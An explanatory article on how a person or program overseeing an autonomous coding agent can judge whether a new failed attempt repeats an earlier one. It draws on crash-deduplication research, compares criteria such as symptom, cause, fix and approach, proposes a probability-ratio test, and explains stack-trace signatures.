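# Telling when an autonomous agent is repeating the same failed approach

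## Agent runs, attempts and failures

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps. At each step, it acts on files, websites or other software and uses the result to choose what to do next. Agents often fail on the way to a solution, just as a programmer might fix a bug only on the third try. Failure becomes a problem when an agent rewords its plan or rewrites its code, then fails again for the same reason. Such a run can use up hours and money without getting closer to an answer.

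An overseer is a person or program that watches an agent's run and may warn, redirect or stop it. To deal with repetition, an overseer has to decide whether a new failure repeats an earlier one. Software engineers face a similar question when they work out which users' crash reports come from the same bug, or whether two differently worded reports describe the same bug. Their methods have measured error rates, so they are useful to consult when judging agent failures.

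### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model receives a text prompt containing the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. It then either replies to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the surrounding program (the harness) runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle can include hundreds of tool calls and ends when the model replies without requesting another. An observation is whatever the environment returns after an action, such as file contents, a test result or an error message.

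Other agents have more ways to stop. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that also halts when the model calls a tool that signals completion, when an allowance for recovering from errors runs out, or when the number of cycles reaches a cap. The allowance and the cap limit how long an agent can go on failing, whatever the reason.

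A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so during long runs the harness has to cut older material from the model's input. Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length, and OpenDev starts to mask older observations when the available space is 80% full. Late in a run, the model may no longer have the details of an attempt that failed an hour earlier. OpenDev's saved session keeps the full conversation, so an overseer can use it to compare a new attempt with one the model can no longer see.

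### What the record contains

The ordered record of an agent's actions and of what each one returned is a trajectory. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define it as a sequence of triples:

(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)

Here t is a thought, the reasoning the model writes out; a is an action, such as an edit or a test run; and r is the result, or observation. Their 120 trajectories held 2,822 triples, or about 24 each. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) studied 143,209 runs in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*. On a shared set of 110 tasks, the recent models they compared averaged from 13 to 54 tool calls per task, depending on the model and its effort setting.

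The length of a run depends on what counts as a step. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts each thought, action and result separately, so a run of 24 thought-action-result triples would have 72 steps. A rule such as "step in after 30 steps without success" is therefore unclear unless it defines a step.

How much of this an overseer can see depends on what the log records. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research system that logs the complete context before each model call, every tool call and any change to the files in the agent's workspace. An overseer can use such a log to tell for certain whether the agent edited anything between two test runs. Most logs hold less, and they tend to leave out the agent's reasons. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, outputs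 and timings, while fewer keep any account of why the agent acted.

Part of the gap is deliberate. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but recent Claude models return it only on request. Codex likewise receives a readable summary of the reasoning, together with an encrypted version. The overseer therefore often sees only a paraphrase of the thought in the triple, or nothing, though the thought would be the most direct evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Badertdinov and Golubev studied only tool calls and their results.

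People also struggle with these records. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who used coding agents daily or nearly so, with runs lasting from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 described difficulty recovering what an agent had decided and why. The sample is small, but these were experienced users, and newcomers would probably find it harder.

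### Six attempts at one bug

In this invented example, a program reads records from a text file, one per line. Its tokenizer splits the text into lines, and its parser turns each line into a record. A test supplies a file with three records but gets two back, so it fails with the message "2 != 3". The fault is in the tokenizer, which treats a line as finished only when it reaches a newline, the invisible character that ends a line. The last line of this file has no newline, so the tokenizer drops it.

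An agent with instructions to make the test pass goes through six attempts.

| Attempt | What the agent does | What the test run returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wraps the parse call in an error guard, which is code that catches an error and carries on | "2 != 3" |
| 2 | Reruns the test with no edit | "2 != 3" |
| 3 | Puts the same guard in the calling function, under new names | "2 != 3" |
| 4 | Changes the tokenizer, but wrongly | "2 != 3" |
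| 5 | Tries the guard again through a new wrapper function | Stops on an ImportError |
| 6 | Repairs the tokenizer for one of two line-ending styles | "2 != 3", but another failing test now passes |

The guard could never have worked because the parser raises no error for it to catch. The parser handles two lines correctly and never receives the third. The ImportError in attempt 5 means that Python could not load a piece of code that the new wrapper needs. Files made on Windows usually mark the end of a line with two characters, while other systems use one. The agent's repair in attempt 6 covers only one of these styles, and the test file uses the other.

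### Symptom and cause

Debugging textbooks distinguish what goes wrong in a program from what someone sees. *How Failures Come to Be*, the opening chapter of O'Reilly's *Why Programs Fail*, describes three stages. A programmer creates a defect in the code. When the code runs, the defect infects the program's state, which is the data it holds at that moment. The infection later becomes visible as a failure. According to lecture slides from Saarland University, every failure results from a defect, but some defects never cause a failure. In the example, the defect is the tokenizer's rule about newlines, the infection is a list of two lines instead of three, and the failure is the broken test. The defect would go unnoticed if every file in the test suite ended with a newline.

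The message "2 != 3" is the symptom, and the tokenizer's rule is the cause. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on running large services, defines the symptom as "what's broken" and the cause as "why", and notes that the "why" may be only an intermediate cause. For example, "the parser received two lines" correctly explains why the test failed, but it is one stage short of the defect. This matters when comparing failures by cause, because two people who agree on every fact about a run could still name different stages as the cause.

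Agents' own edits add new defects, which makes a repeated approach harder to recognize. The ImportError comes from the wrapper that the agent has just written, and it hides the old problem because the program stops before the test can count any records. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) labels the steps of coding agents by fixed rules based on the action and the observation, and gives an edit followed by an ImportError a different label from a test run that ends in a test failure. Attempts 1 and 5 therefore get different labels, although both rely on the guard. Attempts 1 and 4 look alike under these rules because each is a clean edit followed by a failing test, even though they try unrelated ideas.

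A failing program usually prints more than one line of symptom. Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation*, define a stack trace as a snapshot of the function calls that were active when an error occurred. (A function is a named block of code that other code can call.) For attempt 1 it might look like this, with the most recent call at the top:

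```
AssertionError: 2 != 3
  at check_equal         (testkit.py:41)
  at test_three_records  (test_records.py:12)
  at run_test            (testkit.py:88)
  at main                (run_tests.py:5)
```

The first line names the error. Each line below it is a frame, which represents one active call and typically gives the function's name, the file and the line number. From the bottom up, the frames show that `main` called `run_test`, which called the test, which called the comparison that failed. The tokenizer doesn't appear because it had returned before the test compared the two numbers. Attempts 2, 3, 4 and 6 would print the same five lines, since none of the agent's edits touch the functions in them.

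### Where one attempt ends

The table of six attempts makes the job look easier than it is, because a real log is one long sequence of actions that isn't divided into attempts. Attempt 1 alone might consist of opening the test file, searching for the parser, reading it, editing it and running the test. Here, an attempt starts with an idea for solving the problem and ends with a check of whether it worked. The check appears in the log, but the overseer usually has to infer the idea.

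In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, Wei (2026) instructed agents to declare each new hypothesis about the cause of the problem, and treated everything up to the next declaration as one phase. Cutting a run every fixed number of steps does not work well, because it can split one investigation in two or combine the end of one idea with the start of the next. The phases varied widely in length, with a median of 9.5 tool calls, and a tenth of them had around 37 or more.

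Wei then removed the declarations from 13 trajectories and tried to find the 40 boundaries again from the commands and their outputs. Wei placed 62 marks, of which 24 matched a boundary to within one step. The same number of marks placed at random would have matched 11.5 on average. These figures are rough because Wei was the only reader, had designed the scheme and did not know the code well. An expert might do better. A rule that placed a mark after every test run did no better than chance.

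Wei's phases would also divide the example differently from the six attempts. Attempts 1 to 3 would form a single phase because they share one hypothesis, that the parser is throwing an error. Attempt 2 may not even count as an attempt, because it included no edit and could only be testing whether the first result was a fluke. An overseer who compares whole phases would find no repetition within the first three attempts, because all three belong to the same phase.

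### Two kinds of mistake

An overseer who compares failures can mistake two different failures for the same one (a false merge) or two instances of one failure for different ones (a false split). Al Mamun and colleagues give a real example of each from crash reports for Eclipse, a programming tool. Two of the reports show the same error, the same first frame and a run of 27 identical frames further down, yet developers had traced them to different bugs. A careless comparison would merge them. Another two reports come from one bug, but one trace contains an extra call in the middle, so a comparison that requires an exact match would split them. When the overseer is watching an agent, a false merge may interrupt the agent while it is trying a new approach, and a false split lets it repeat the failed one.

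Suppose a program compares 1,000 pairs of attempts, and that someone has established the right answer for each pair. The counts are invented.

| | Really the same failure | Really different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program answers "same" | 80 | 40 (false merges) | 120 |
| Program answers "different" | 20 (false splits) | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of "same" answers that are right, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of true matches that the program finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The same measures give Wei's search for boundaries a precision of 24 in 62 (39%) and a recall of 24 in 40 (60%). A program can easily raise one figure at the expense of the other. For example, a program that always answers "same" has perfect recall but would be useless to an overseer.

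The base rate is how common the target is among all the cases examined, which in the table is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. It strongly affects precision. If only 10 of the 1,000 pairs were true matches, the same program, equally good at telling pairs apart, would find 8 of them but wrongly merge about 44 of the other 990, and precision would fall from 67% to about 15%. The base rate also depends on what is counted. Al Mamun and colleagues cite a finding that 72% of crash reports for the IntelliJ programming platform were duplicates, but two of those reports picked at random may well come from different bugs. A precision figure from crash reports therefore cannot be assumed to hold for agents, where repetition may be more or less common.

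The overseer has to judge which of the six attempts repeat an earlier failure while the agent is still running. There are only fifteen pairs to compare, but there is no answer key. Attempts 2, 3, 4 and 6 end with the same message as attempt 1, and attempt 5 ends with a new one.

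## What makes two failures the same

Attempt 5 reuses an earlier idea but ends with a new error message, so whether it repeats attempt 1 depends on what the overseer compares. The overseer could compare at least five things. In the definitions below, A is a failed attempt and B is a later attempt in the same run.

| Criterion | B is the same failure as A if |
|---|---|
| Same symptom | the final check returns the same visible sign, here the same message from the same test |
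| Same cause | the same defect or obstacle produces both symptoms |
| Same fix | one change to the code would make both checks pass |
| Same approach | B rests on the same idea of what the problem is and makes the same kind of change |
| No new information | B's observations rule out no explanation that was still open before B |

The next table applies the criteria to the six attempts. Each entry compares an attempt with attempt 1, except those in the last column, which compare it with everything the agent had already seen.

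| Attempt | Same symptom | Same cause | Same fix | Same approach | No new information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guard around the parse call | – | – | – | – | No: it counts against a parser error |
| 2. Rerun with no edit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No change to compare | Yes, unless the result could have been a fluke |
| 3. Guard in the calling function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Wrong change to the tokenizer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
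| 5. Guard through a new wrapper | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, about the missing record |
| 6. Tokenizer repair for one line-ending style | Yes, for this test | Yes, what remains of it | Yes | No | No |

Only attempt 3 repeats attempt 1 on every count. An overseer who watched only the error messages would stop the agent at attempt 4, when it had moved on to a new idea, and let it continue at attempt 5, when it had gone back to the old one.

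Whether an attempt returns a new message also doesn't determine how much the agent learns from it. Attempt 4 returns an old message, yet it rules out one version of the tokenizer repair. Attempt 5 returns a new message, but the agent learns only that its wrapper is broken. George, Ray and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction when they labeled agent runs by hand for *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*. In a productive cycle, the agent calls the same tool repeatedly but gets closer to its goal each time, while in a "silent cycle" it repeats an action that only regenerates what it already has. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule, which treats a step as adding nothing if the same call has already returned the same observation. That rule suits attempt 2, but it would also flag the test run that ends attempt 4, even though that attempt ruled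 out a repair.

### One message, two bugs

Pham, Khurana and colleagues, in *Bucketing Failing Tests via Symbolic Analysis*, give a small program in which one symptom has two causes. The program computes 2ˣ + x! and adds the sum of the whole numbers up to y. Its power function returns 2 instead of 1 when x is 0. Its factorial function stops one multiplication too early, which makes the result wrong once x reaches 2. Of the nine inputs they try, with x and y each running from 0 to 2, six fail at the same line with identical stack traces, three because of the power function and three because of the factorial function. One bug can also produce different stack traces, as *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for tools that test the software built into devices, illustrates with two crashes.

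Comparing causes would classify both examples correctly, but it helps less with an agent. An agent working on one bug meets the same cause on every attempt until it fixes the bug. Attempts 3 and 6 both fail from the same cause as attempt 1, although attempt 3 is useless and attempt 6 is half of a correct repair. The overseer learns from a shared cause only that the bug is still there, which the failing test already showed.

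### Letting the fix decide

Crash researchers establish that two crashes share a cause by repairing the program and seeing which crashes stop. The method is popular in work on fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. One bug can produce thousands of crashing inputs, so researchers need to know how many bugs they have found.

A precise version comes from van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues (2018), in *Semantic Crash Bucketing*. Let P be the program, Tᵢ the correct fix for bug i, and bᵢ the bucket of inputs that crash P because of bug i. Their "Ideal Bucketing" requires two things of every fix:

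- Tᵢ(P), the repaired program, does not crash on any input in bᵢ.
- Tᵢ(P) still crashes on every input in every other bucket.

In Pham and colleagues' example, repairing the power function would fix the three tests in which x is 0 but leave the other three failing. Sorting failures by the fix they need therefore separates ones that the error line and the stack trace would group together.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) describes how to use a project's history to tell which crashes come from the same bug. The researchers built 812 successive versions of a program called cxxfilt and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each. If an input stopped crashing at some version, they assigned it to the bug that version had fixed. Nine fixes accounted for nearly all of the inputs. An unrelated edit can also stop a crash by rearranging the program's memory while leaving the bug in place, so the researchers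 added tools that report memory errors even when the program doesn't crash.

Grouping crashes by the fix that stops them requires a fix, and nobody has one when a new crash comes in. Van Tonder and colleagues therefore generate rough substitutes for fixes. For example, a program may crash when it follows a null pointer, a reference that points to nothing. Their tool finds the null variable, inserts a check just before the crash point that makes the program exit safely, and confirms that the original crash no longer occurs. It then runs the other crashing inputs on the altered program and groups those that no longer crash. Generating a substitute and checking it against the original crash took 18 seconds on average. For 19 of 21 bugs in six projects, the substitutes grouped the crashes exactly as the developers' own fixes did.

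The two exceptions were bugs in the database program SQLite. The developers' fix for each acted early in the program's execution, before the bad data could spread, but the substitute acted only where the original input crashed. It therefore missed a few other inputs for which the same bad data caused a crash elsewhere. A fix placed near the symptom can share some of the symptom's unreliability as a sign of the underlying bug.

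*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch security flaws without human help. Four of the seven finalists calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop every known crash, to avoid submitting two patches for the same flaw.

An overseer of an agent would have to change the method in one respect. Crash researchers run the same program on different inputs, but in an agent's run the test stays the same and each attempt changes the program. Two failures then have the "same fix" if one change, applied to the code as each attempt left it, would make the test pass both times. Applying one change to different versions of the code can be awkward. Van Tonder and colleagues had to adapt developers' patches by hand to make them work on an earlier version of SQLite, because other edits had come in between.

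### Patches with two repairs, and defects with two patches

The definition only works if each patch repairs one bug. Van Tonder and colleagues point out that a developer could stop every crash in a program by making it exit on its first line. That "fix" would put all the program's bugs into one bucket. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* specifies a suitably minimal fix, which excludes this case, but real patches often contain changes that aren't part of the fix. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) estimates that only 22% to 38% of the changed lines in developers' bug-fixing commits (saved sets of changes) contribute to the fix. *FixMiner* (2018) cites an earlier finding that 11% to 39% of fixing commits include unrelated changes.

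These figures overstate the danger, because many of the extra lines are in documentation and tests and cannot stop a crash. False merges come from a second repair in the same patch. The cxxfilt researchers found only one such commit, which they split into five separate fixes. They inspected the code and judged what counted as one bug, which they call "a subjective question with no easy answer".

Attempts 1 and 5 are a harder case. They need different fixes, but they can appear to share one because a patch that repairs the tokenizer and corrects the wrapper's import would make the test pass after either attempt. Splitting the patch shows the difference. The tokenizer repair alone is enough after attempt 1, but after attempt 5 the test needs both halves. Correcting only the import brings back "2 != 3", and repairing only the tokenizer leaves the ImportError.

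Van Tonder and colleagues discuss the equivalent case of a single input that triggers two bugs. Fixing either bug alone doesn't stop the crash, so the input belongs in neither bug's bucket. They suggest a separate bucket for the combination but don't pursue this, because inputs from fuzzers usually trigger one bug at a time. Agents probably encounter this case more often, since their edits can add a new defect while the old one remains.

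The opposite difficulty arises when one defect has several possible patches. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) describes a loop that should add up items 1 to N of a list but adds up items 0 to N−1. A programmer can change where the loop starts and stops, or keep those bounds and have it read the next item along. Either change repairs the program, but making both breaks it again, because the loop then adds up items 2 to N+1. The paper defines a fault as a part of a program that could be replaced to make the program correct for more inputs. By this definition the loop has two faults, although it needs only one repair.

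The choice of patch doesn't affect the grouping there, because either patch fixes every failing input. In other cases it does. Van Tonder and colleagues describe a null pointer that a program uses on two paths. Checking the pointer once, before the paths divide, gives one bucket, while checking it separately on each path gives two.

The tokenizer is a similar case. One developer might write a single rule that the end of a file always ends a line. The test that attempt 6 got to pass and the test that still fails would then share one bug, which attempt 6 only partly fixed. Another developer might write a separate patch for each line-ending style. Attempt 6 would then have fully fixed one bug and left another. Both patches are reasonable, and the agent did the same thing either way.

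### Comparing ideas

Computer scientists have studied the similar question of when two programs express the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise definition will match what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's procedure for finding the largest number that divides two others. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, while the usual modern version divides and keeps the remainder, which takes fewer steps. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm, but a child who has learned to subtract but not divide could carry out only Euclid's version.

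They explain that the answer depends on the purpose. A programmer working on small devices may treat two versions as different because one needs much more memory, which a programmer working on large computers would consider a detail. A mathematician who wants to use the method in a proof cares mainly about the underlying idea. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) does define a relation that captures the intuition of sameness reasonably well, but only for programs that turn a fixed number of bits into another fixed number of bits.

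An agent's approach is less precisely defined than a program. Attempts 4 and 6 take the same approach if both are described as "repair the tokenizer", but different approaches if one is described as "handle a missing newline" and the other as "handle one style of line ending". Nothing in the log determines which description is right. If Blass and colleagues are right that sameness depends on purpose, the overseer should choose the description that suits the decision at hand.

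### An evidential criterion

That suggests a different way to define repetition. The argument for it has four premises:

1. What counts as the same depends on what the comparison is for.
2. An overseer compares attempts in order to decide whether a new one should go ahead.
3. That decision depends largely on the new attempt's chance of success.
4. Repetition matters to the decision because an earlier failure is evidence that the new attempt will fail too.

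It follows that the overseer should count B as a repeat of A if A's failure sharply lowers the chance that B succeeds. This is a proposed analysis and not an established standard in software engineering. In symbols, the overseer calculates

R = P(B succeeds | A failed) ÷ P(B succeeds)

The vertical bar means "given that". Both probabilities are otherwise based on what the overseer knew before A's result. If R is 1, A's failure has no bearing on B. If R is close to 0, A's failure has almost ruled B out. Any cutoff for R is a choice, and the examples here use 0.25.

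Suppose that, before attempt 1, the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that the parser is throwing an error, a 40% chance that the tokenizer is at fault and a 30% chance that the problem lies elsewhere. Adding a guard works 90% of the time if the parser is throwing an error, and never otherwise. Changing the tokenizer works 50% of the time if the tokenizer is at fault. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that mistakes in carrying out different attempts are independent.

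Attempt 3, the second guard, starts with a 27% chance of success. Once attempt 1 has failed, the chance of a parser error drops from 30% to about 4%, and attempt 3's chance of success drops to 3.7%. R is 0.14, so attempt 3 is a repeat. Attempt 4 starts at 20%, but attempt 1's failure makes a tokenizer fault more likely and raises attempt 4's chance to 27%. R is 1.4, so attempt 1's failure is a reason to go ahead with attempt 4. The calculation for attempt 5 is similar to the one for attempt 3, because it doesn't use attempt 5's new error message. The overseer can do these calculations when the agent proposes an attempt, without waiting for the result.

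Premise 3 is the easiest to dispute. An attempt that is unlikely to succeed can still be worthwhile for what it reveals, as when a programmer changes something just to see whether the error moves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends allowing another attempt when an outside observation has changed the available evidence, and not merely because the last attempt failed. An overseer who uses R should therefore exempt attempts meant as experiments.

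*MortarBench* (2026) measures probabilities of this kind by testing agents on mortgage applications and posing each question twice, with different sets of documents. A baseline Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong if it got the first wrong as if it got the first right. For the other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. *MortarBench* attributes most errors to consistent false beliefs rather than random guessing. However, the ratio would also rise if some questions were harder than others, and R has the same ambiguity.

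### Hopeless attempts, broken environments and clumsy work

Suppose B is almost certain to fail for a reason unrelated to A. For example, the agent repairs the tokenizer in a copy of the file that the test never loads. B's chance of success is about zero both before and after A fails, so A's failure gives the overseer no reason to call B a repeat. B is not a repeat, although the overseer may still want to stop it.

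A more troublesome case is an overseer who has read the parser and knows for certain that it raises no error. This overseer gives attempt 3 no chance even before attempt 1 fails, so R is zero divided by zero and the criterion can't be applied, even though the agent has tried one useless idea twice. A very low chance is less of a problem. If the overseer put the probability of a parser error at one in a thousand, R would still be about 0.1. One remedy is to calculate R using only what the agent knew at the time.

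A broken environment causes the opposite mistake. If the test runner keeps loading an old saved copy of the program, for example, no edit can affect the result. An overseer might think there is a 50% chance of this, and that each of three unrelated repairs would have an 80% chance of working in a sound environment. Each repair then starts with a 40% chance of working. If one fails, the chance for each of the others drops to 13%. If a second fails, the chance for the third drops to 3%, which gives an R of 0.08 against the two failures together. The third repair would count as a repeat even though the agent has never tried anything like it.

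Difficult tasks have a similar effect. In an example from *The Retry Tax* (2026), an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, and its attempts at any one task are independent. The agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on its first attempt at a task picked at random. If it fails, the task is probably a hard one, so its chance of succeeding on the next attempt is only 18%. R is therefore 0.36, even though the attempts share no approach.

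*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave different models the same chains of programming requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% expected if the positions were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) traces the explanation for such shared failures to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Which model wrote the code also matters, since *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs from the same model tend to fail on the same inputs.

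The overseer can correct for shared difficulty by asking whether A's failure lowers B's chance of success more than it lowers that of an unrelated approach. In the example of the broken test runner, B's chance falls no more than any other approach's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a more direct check, in which the controlling program works out whether the failure came from the agent's work, the environment or the test itself before allowing another attempt. If the environment is broken, further attempts are a waste, but the remedy is to repair the environment rather than change the approach.

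Finally, an agent may have the right idea and carry it out badly. In attempt 4 the agent changed the tokenizer incorrectly, and in attempt 6 it made a better change. Under the original guesses, a tokenizer change works half the time if the tokenizer is at fault, so the failure of attempt 4 lowers the chance that another tokenizer change will work from 20% to 12.5%. R is 0.63, and the overseer correctly lets the agent try again. If the overseer instead believes that the agent carries out such changes correctly 95% of the time, the chance falls from 38% to 3%, and R is 0.08. Trusting the agent's skill this much would lead the overseer to conclude that the idea was wrong and block the approach that was about to work.

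The overseer can reduce this risk by using everything A returned, not just the fact that it failed. If the log shows that attempt 4 searched for the wrong character, that slip explains the failure, and the tokenizer is still a likely cause of the original problem. If A returned only "2 != 3", the overseer has to rely on a general estimate of how often the agent makes slips.

A's failure can also lower B's chance by harming the agent. A failed attempt stays in the model's input and may mislead it. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a formula for this, with one chance of success for the first attempt, p₀, and another for every attempt that follows a failure, p₁:

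P(success within K attempts) = p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

If both chances are 50%, the agent succeeds within four attempts 94% of the time. If p₁ is 20%, that falls to 74%. In the second case, R would be low even for a completely new approach, and the best response might be to restart the agent with a clean history. To isolate repetition, the overseer would have to estimate B's chance for an agent that had not been through A.

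The criterion also depends on the order of the attempts, so B can repeat A even if A would not have repeated B. If a thorough repair that covers both line-ending styles fails, a repair that covers only one of them has almost no chance, but if the narrow repair fails first, the thorough one may still work. This suits an overseer, who always compares a new attempt with an old one, but "repeats" therefore does not mean "is the same as".

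### Similar is not the same

Sorting failures into groups requires a transitive definition of "the same", meaning that if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Having identical error messages meets this requirement, but being similar does not.

Suppose an overseer scores two attempts by dividing the number of edits they share by the number of different edits they contain between them, and treats a score of 0.6 or more as a match. In this invented example, an agent makes three attempts:

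- X puts a guard on the parse call and another on the calling function.
- Y keeps both guards and also changes the tokenizer.
- Z keeps the guard on the calling function and the tokenizer change, but drops the guard on the parse call.

| Pair | Shared edits | Different edits in total | Score | Match at 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Y and Z | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | Yes |
| X and Z | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | No |

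A program that adds an attempt to a group whenever it matches any member would put X, Y and Z together, even though X doesn't change the tokenizer and Z depends on changing it. If the program required a match with every member, it could group Y with either X or Z, depending on the order of comparison. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would separate all three, including the pairs that are nearly alike.

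Blass and colleagues show that such a chain can lead from one algorithm to another, using Blass's way of sorting exam papers. Blass divides the pile into small stacks, sorts each by inserting papers one at a time, and then merges the stacks. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to change the method. But if they grow until there is only one, there is nothing to merge and the method is insertion sort. If they shrink to one paper each, only merging is left and the method is mergesort. Computer scientists regard these as different algorithms, yet no single change in stack size turns one into the other.

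*When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), a later work with the same title, proposes measuring the distance between programs instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. This avoids assuming that a sharp boundary exists, but an overseer deciding whether to interrupt an agent still has to set a threshold. Using language models to judge pairs doesn't remove the difficulty. The security system in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) shows two crash reports to three models and treats them as duplicates if at least two models agree. The models could still match X with Y and Y with Z but not X with Z.

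A high similarity score can mislead even for a single pair of outputs. George and colleagues compared the outputs of an agent that looked up share prices, and found that data for two companies could score as highly similar even when the prices differed substantially. Presumably most of the text was alike, and the prices had little effect on the score.

Chains of similar attempts are a particular risk with agents because a good agent often works in small steps. Each version of its code may closely resemble the one before, even though the fiftieth has little in common with the first. An overseer who links each version to the previous one would treat all fifty as the same failure and interrupt an agent that was making steady progress. It is safer to compare each new attempt directly with every earlier failure and count only the ones it matches.

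## Grouping crashes by a short signature

To avoid chains of near matches, programmers who sort crash reports often compute a short key, called a signature, from each crash and put two crashes in the same bucket only if their keys are equal. This is also fast, because a program can look up a new key in an index instead of comparing the new crash with every earlier one. The hard part is deciding what to put in the key. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes keys computed from stack traces as one of the oldest and most widely used ways to remove duplicate crashes.

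### Building a key

A small program from *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* illustrates the method. Its `format` function damages a piece of text and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. The functions `f` and `g` both call `format`, so this one bug can produce two different stack traces. In the traces below, the addresses, the line numbers and the call to `strlen` (a library function that measures the length of text) are invented. Trace 2 comes from a later version of the program, with three lines added near the top of the file.

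```
Trace 1
Segmentation fault at 0x602000f8
  0x7f21c0a1  strlen                   (libc.so)
  0x55d0a4e1  output  (s=0x602000f8)   (report.c:61)
  0x55d0a513  prepare (s=0x602000f8)   (report.c:54)
  0x55d0a577  format  (s=0x602000f8)   (report.c:47)
  0x55d0a5c2  f                        (report.c:12)
  0x55d0a640  main                     (report.c:80)

Trace 2
Segmentation fault at 0x60400a30
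  0x7fb3e0a1  strlen                   (libc.so)
  0x5601c4f5  output  (s=0x60400a30)   (report.c:64)
  0x5601c527  prepare (s=0x60400a30)   (report.c:57)
  0x5601c58b  format  (s=0x60400a30)   (report.c:50)
  0x5601c5f0  g                        (report.c:21)
  0x5601c654  main                     (report.c:83)
```

No line of one trace is identical to a line of the other. A typical program for grouping crashes would process each trace in five steps:

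1. Take the type of fault. Here it is a segmentation fault, which means that the program touched memory it had no right to use.
2. Drop the frames that belong to the system and its libraries, here `strlen`. Thousands of programs call it, so its presence says little about this bug.
3. Strip out addresses, argument values and line numbers. Addresses can change every time the program runs, and line numbers shift whenever someone edits the file above them.
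4. Keep the top few function names, here three.
5. Join what remains into a key and compare it with the keys of earlier crashes.

Both traces give `segmentation fault | output | prepare | format`, so the program correctly puts them in one bucket. Many tools then convert the key into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same key. Fuzzing researchers therefore call the result a stack hash.

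### Choosing the frames

The top of a stack trace often shows how a program reacted to a problem rather than where the problem arose. In *Evaluate ignoring X11/GDK/glib error functions when generating the signature*, gsvelto describes two crashes reported to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. They had different causes but the same signature, because their top frames came from library functions that handle and log errors. gsvelto proposed ignoring eight of these functions so that the signature would start further down the trace. Keeping them and adding more frames below would also have separated the crashes, but it would have made the signature "comically long".

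Mozilla's *Signature Generation* documentation describes how the system computes these keys using lists of functions that developers maintain. The system first looks for functions that mark the start of the useful part of a trace and discards everything above them. It then skips any function on an "irrelevant" list. If a function is on a "prefix" list, the system adds it to the key and moves on to the next frame. It stops once it has added a function that is on neither list. In the example, if developers had put `output` and `prepare` on the prefix list, the function part of the key would be `output | prepare | format`. If they had listed neither, it would be `output` alone. The length of the key therefore depends on what developers have learned about each function.

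Those lists and rules need regular upkeep. In 2015, Mozilla removed two kinds of detail from its keys (KaiRo, 2015, *Shortening Crash Signatures*). The first was the list of data types that C++ programmers attach to some function names. These lists often varied widely between crashes from the same bug. The second was the list of arguments. In more than four years of working with crashes, KaiRo could not recall argument lists helping to tell any bugs apart, but a patch that changed an argument's type often broke the link between a bug and its key. This is one analyst's recollection, not a measurement, but it suggests that some details add false splits while preventing few or no false merges.

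Other details are harder to judge. In *AllocInfo::GetInChunk should be added to the signature prefix list*, pbone reports that a memory-management function was causing false merges. It appeared at the top of many crashes in which a program had released the same piece of memory twice, so the key grouped them together whatever the cause. Adding the next frame to the key is the obvious remedy, but it would give one crash several keys because, as a reply points out, the compiler folds some of these functions into the code that calls them, and does so differently from one build to another. The reply suggests skipping every memory-management frame, but only for this type of crash, because always skipping them would hide bugs in the memory manager itself.

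Even a good signature can stop working as the software changes. *Socorro signature generation overhaul and command line interface* (2017), a retrospective on Mozilla's system, warns that a problem will probably look different after six months because Firefox and the libraries it uses have changed. An agent edits its own program between attempts, so similar changes can happen within minutes.

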